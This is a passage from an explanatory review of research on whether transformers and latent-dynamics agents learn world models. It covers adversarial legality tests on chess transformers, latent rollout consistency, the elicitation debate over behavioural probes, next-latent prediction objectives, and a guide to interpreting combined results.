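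In one test, an adversary played white against 24 transformers trained on chess games. It always chose the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. Each model played from 1,000 openings taken from its own training data.

None of the models was sound, although those trained on the largest datasets chose legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time in ordinary tests. These are the results for ordinary next-token training on 10 million random games:

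| How white chooses moves | Games in which the model makes an illegal move |
|---|---|
| The model's own preferred legal move | 17% |
| At random | 67% |
| To provoke an illegal reply | 97% |

The first figure is unsurprising, because an error rate of 0.25% per move gives a 16% chance of at least one illegal move in 70 replies. The adversary's 97% shows that the errors are easy to find by searching for them. Game length may account for some of the failures, because many of the models became unreliable soon after move 150, the length of the longest training games.

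A model trained on 16 million human games seemed much more robust. The adversary succeeded in fewer than 40% of games that began with openings from the training data, but in 86% of games that began with 60 random moves. The model's apparent ability to follow the rules therefore depended partly on familiar positions.

Balogh and Jelasity also tried an adversary that makes the board hard to decode with a linear probe. If the model chose its moves using the decoded board, this attack should have been effective, but it was often weaker than playing at random. For the model trained on 10 million random games, only 14% of the illegal moves the adversary provoked would have been legal on the decoded board. The model played the other 86% even though the decoded board was accurate enough to rule them out.

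They conclude that the decoded board has little causal role in most of the models. That may be too strong, because their linear probes read only the last layer, and a model could have used the board in earlier layers. The Othello interventions changed the predicted moves, and they altered earlier layers as well.

### A readable state with the wrong dynamics

A world model should also represent how states change. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) studies agents that have a separate dynamics model for this. An encoder turns observations into an internal state, and the dynamics model predicts the next internal state from the current one and an action.

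Their measure, *latent rollout consistency* (LRC), runs the dynamics model several steps ahead on a recorded series of actions, then compares the predicted internal state with the one the encoder produces from the real observations at that time. The score is an R², so 100% means perfect agreement.

A constructed example shows why decoding isn't enough. The task is to swing up and balance a pole on a moving cart. The model's internal state is the true physical state, but its dynamics have added noise. A decoder still recovers the state perfectly at any noise level, because the noise affects only the predictions. But the noise lowers both LRC and task performance.

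Trained agents showed a similar split. These two received a single video frame along with the true velocities:

| Agent | Error in decoded velocity | LRC after 10 steps | LRC after 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 1.8% | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWM | 1.3% | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

TD-MPC2's predictions were nearly useless after 30 steps, yet it did almost as well as a version given the full physical state, which scored 878. TD-MPC2 also learns a policy and estimates of future reward, which can make up for a bad dynamics model. Planning with the dynamics model alone sharply reduced performance for the version trained on ordinary video. LeWM has no policy or reward estimates, and 30 accurate steps weren't enough to plan the whole swing. Success on a task is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent has learned how its world works.

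### When a low score may be the test's fault

The strongest objection to a negative result is that the test may have failed to draw out what the model can do, which researchers call a failure of *elicitation*. *Beyond Behavioural Evaluations for Assessing World Models*, an ICML 2025 workshop paper, argues that anyone who claims a model lacks a robust world model must either examine the model's internals or explain why their behavioural test fully elicits its abilities.

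The paper's argument is about behavioural tests in general, but it applies directly to the inductive bias probe. Fine-tuning for a hundred steps on a hundred examples may be a poor way to get a model to use the state. Longer fine-tuning made the LSTM's predictions less closely related to the Othello board, and plain fine-tuning on the celebrity descriptions hid an inference that Gemini 1.5 Flash could make from its prompt.

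Looking inside the network doesn't always settle the question, because a linear probe can fail even when the network tracks the state. Someone who probed Othello-GPT using only the labels "black" and "white" would find nothing beyond placement, and might conclude that the network doesn't track flips. With the labels "mine" and "yours", the same method reveals the flips. State can also help a network learn without being linearly readable. In the orbital experiments, a linear probe for acceleration had failed on the version that learned force directions best after fine-tuning.

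A positive control is more practical than trying to prove that a test detects everything a network knows, since other settings might always detect more. The investigator trains a second network of the same architecture directly on the state, confirms that it has learned the state, and runs the inductive bias probe on it with the same settings. If the second network also scores badly, the test can't detect knowledge of the state, and the original network's low score is little evidence that it lacks that knowledge. If the second network scores well, the original low score is much harder to attribute to the settings.

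The reply to the objection is that people use foundation models as tools for new tasks, as Vafa and colleagues point out, so a test on one fixed task doesn't measure what people need from them. Linear probes don't solve this problem, because several different sets of states may be readable from the same activations, and a probe doesn't show which of them the model uses. On this view, knowledge that a model can't apply to a new task is of little use. For example, a navigation model that encodes the right intersection in its activations doesn't help a driver if it fails when there is a detour.

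The objection is right that a low R-IB or D-IB doesn't show that the network has not learned the board. But the reply is also right that "this network, fine-tuned in this way on 100 examples, does not generalise by the board" is a complete finding, which no discovery about the activations can overturn. The finding describes a learner, meaning the network together with its fine-tuning recipe, and it matters to anyone who plans to use that recipe. Much of the disagreement comes from treating a result about the learner as a result about the network alone.

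### Does a different training objective help?

Next-token prediction rewards a network for good predictions, whether or not they rely on a compact state. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) adds a second goal. During training, a small extra network predicts the transformer's next final-layer activations from its current ones and the next token. Training updates both networks to reduce the error in this prediction, which encourages the transformer's activations to change in a regular way. The trained transformer can be used without the extra network.

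Teoh and colleagues prove that if both kinds of prediction are perfect, the activations contain everything in the past that helps to predict the future. The theorem doesn't guarantee that two routes to the same state produce the same activations, because a network that stored the entire route would also have all of that information. It therefore takes experiments to find out whether the method compresses routes into states.

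The test used the random-walk taxi data, and random detours replaced 75% of the turns. The effective dimension measures how many independent directions the activations spread over.

| Training objective | Legal next turn | Compression | Effective dimension | Valid trips with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 100% | 0.65 | 160.1 | 85% |
| Several tokens ahead | 100% | 0.64 | 57.7 | 95% |
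| Next token and next activations | 100% | 0.71 | 52.7 | 95% |

The new objective has the best compression score, but the improvement is modest, and predicting several tokens ahead helped just as much with detours. Longer training may matter more, since the 2024 transformer scored 0.50 on compression after one pass through the data, while Teoh and colleagues' ordinary next-token model scored 0.65 after six passes. This comparison is rough because the networks may differ in other ways.

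The benefit also depends on the task. In Countdown, a puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose from 33.1% with next-token training to 58.7%. Predicting several tokens ahead gave 57.3%. For language models with 1.3 billion parameters, the average score on eight standard benchmarks rose only from 58.8% to 59.2%.

Adding a training objective about the state doesn't always help. Balogh and Jelasity trained half of their chess models to output the board as well as the next move, and this had a negligible effect on soundness.

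The taxi results describe outputs and activations, so they don't show whether the new objective changes how a network learns other tasks. Testing that would require running the inductive bias probe on networks trained with and without the objective. The closest evidence is from the orbital experiment, where a temporal training signal that works similarly to the new objective improved the predicted force directions, but that result comes from one pretraining seed.

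### What each pattern of results supports

In this table, "readable" means a decoder clearly beats its floor. "Consistent" means the outputs pass same-state and adversarial tests. "Guides learning" means the network does better than an untrained control on the inductive bias probe, with shortcuts ruled out. Real scores often fall between yes and no. Only an intervention can show that the outputs depend on the state the decoder reads.

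| Readable | Consistent | Guides learning | What an investigator may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The network has very probably learned the states, and this fine-tuning recipe draws on them. |
| Yes | Yes | No | The network behaves as if it tracks the state in its original task, but this recipe doesn't carry that over to new ones. Other recipes might. |
| Yes | No | Yes | The state is available for new tasks. The fault may lie in how the network turns it into its original outputs. |
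| Yes | No | No | The activations contain the information, but there is no evidence that the network uses it. |
| No | Yes | Yes | The network probably stores the state in a form that the decoder can't read. Other labels or a non-linear decoder may find it. |
| No | Yes | No | The network follows the rules on the sequences tested. It may do so without the proposed states, or store them in an unreadable form. |
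| No | No | Yes | Pretraining helps the network to generalise by state, perhaps because it makes the state easy to learn during fine-tuning. |
| No | No | No | There is no evidence for this world model. A claim that the network lacks it also needs positive controls that pass the same tests. |
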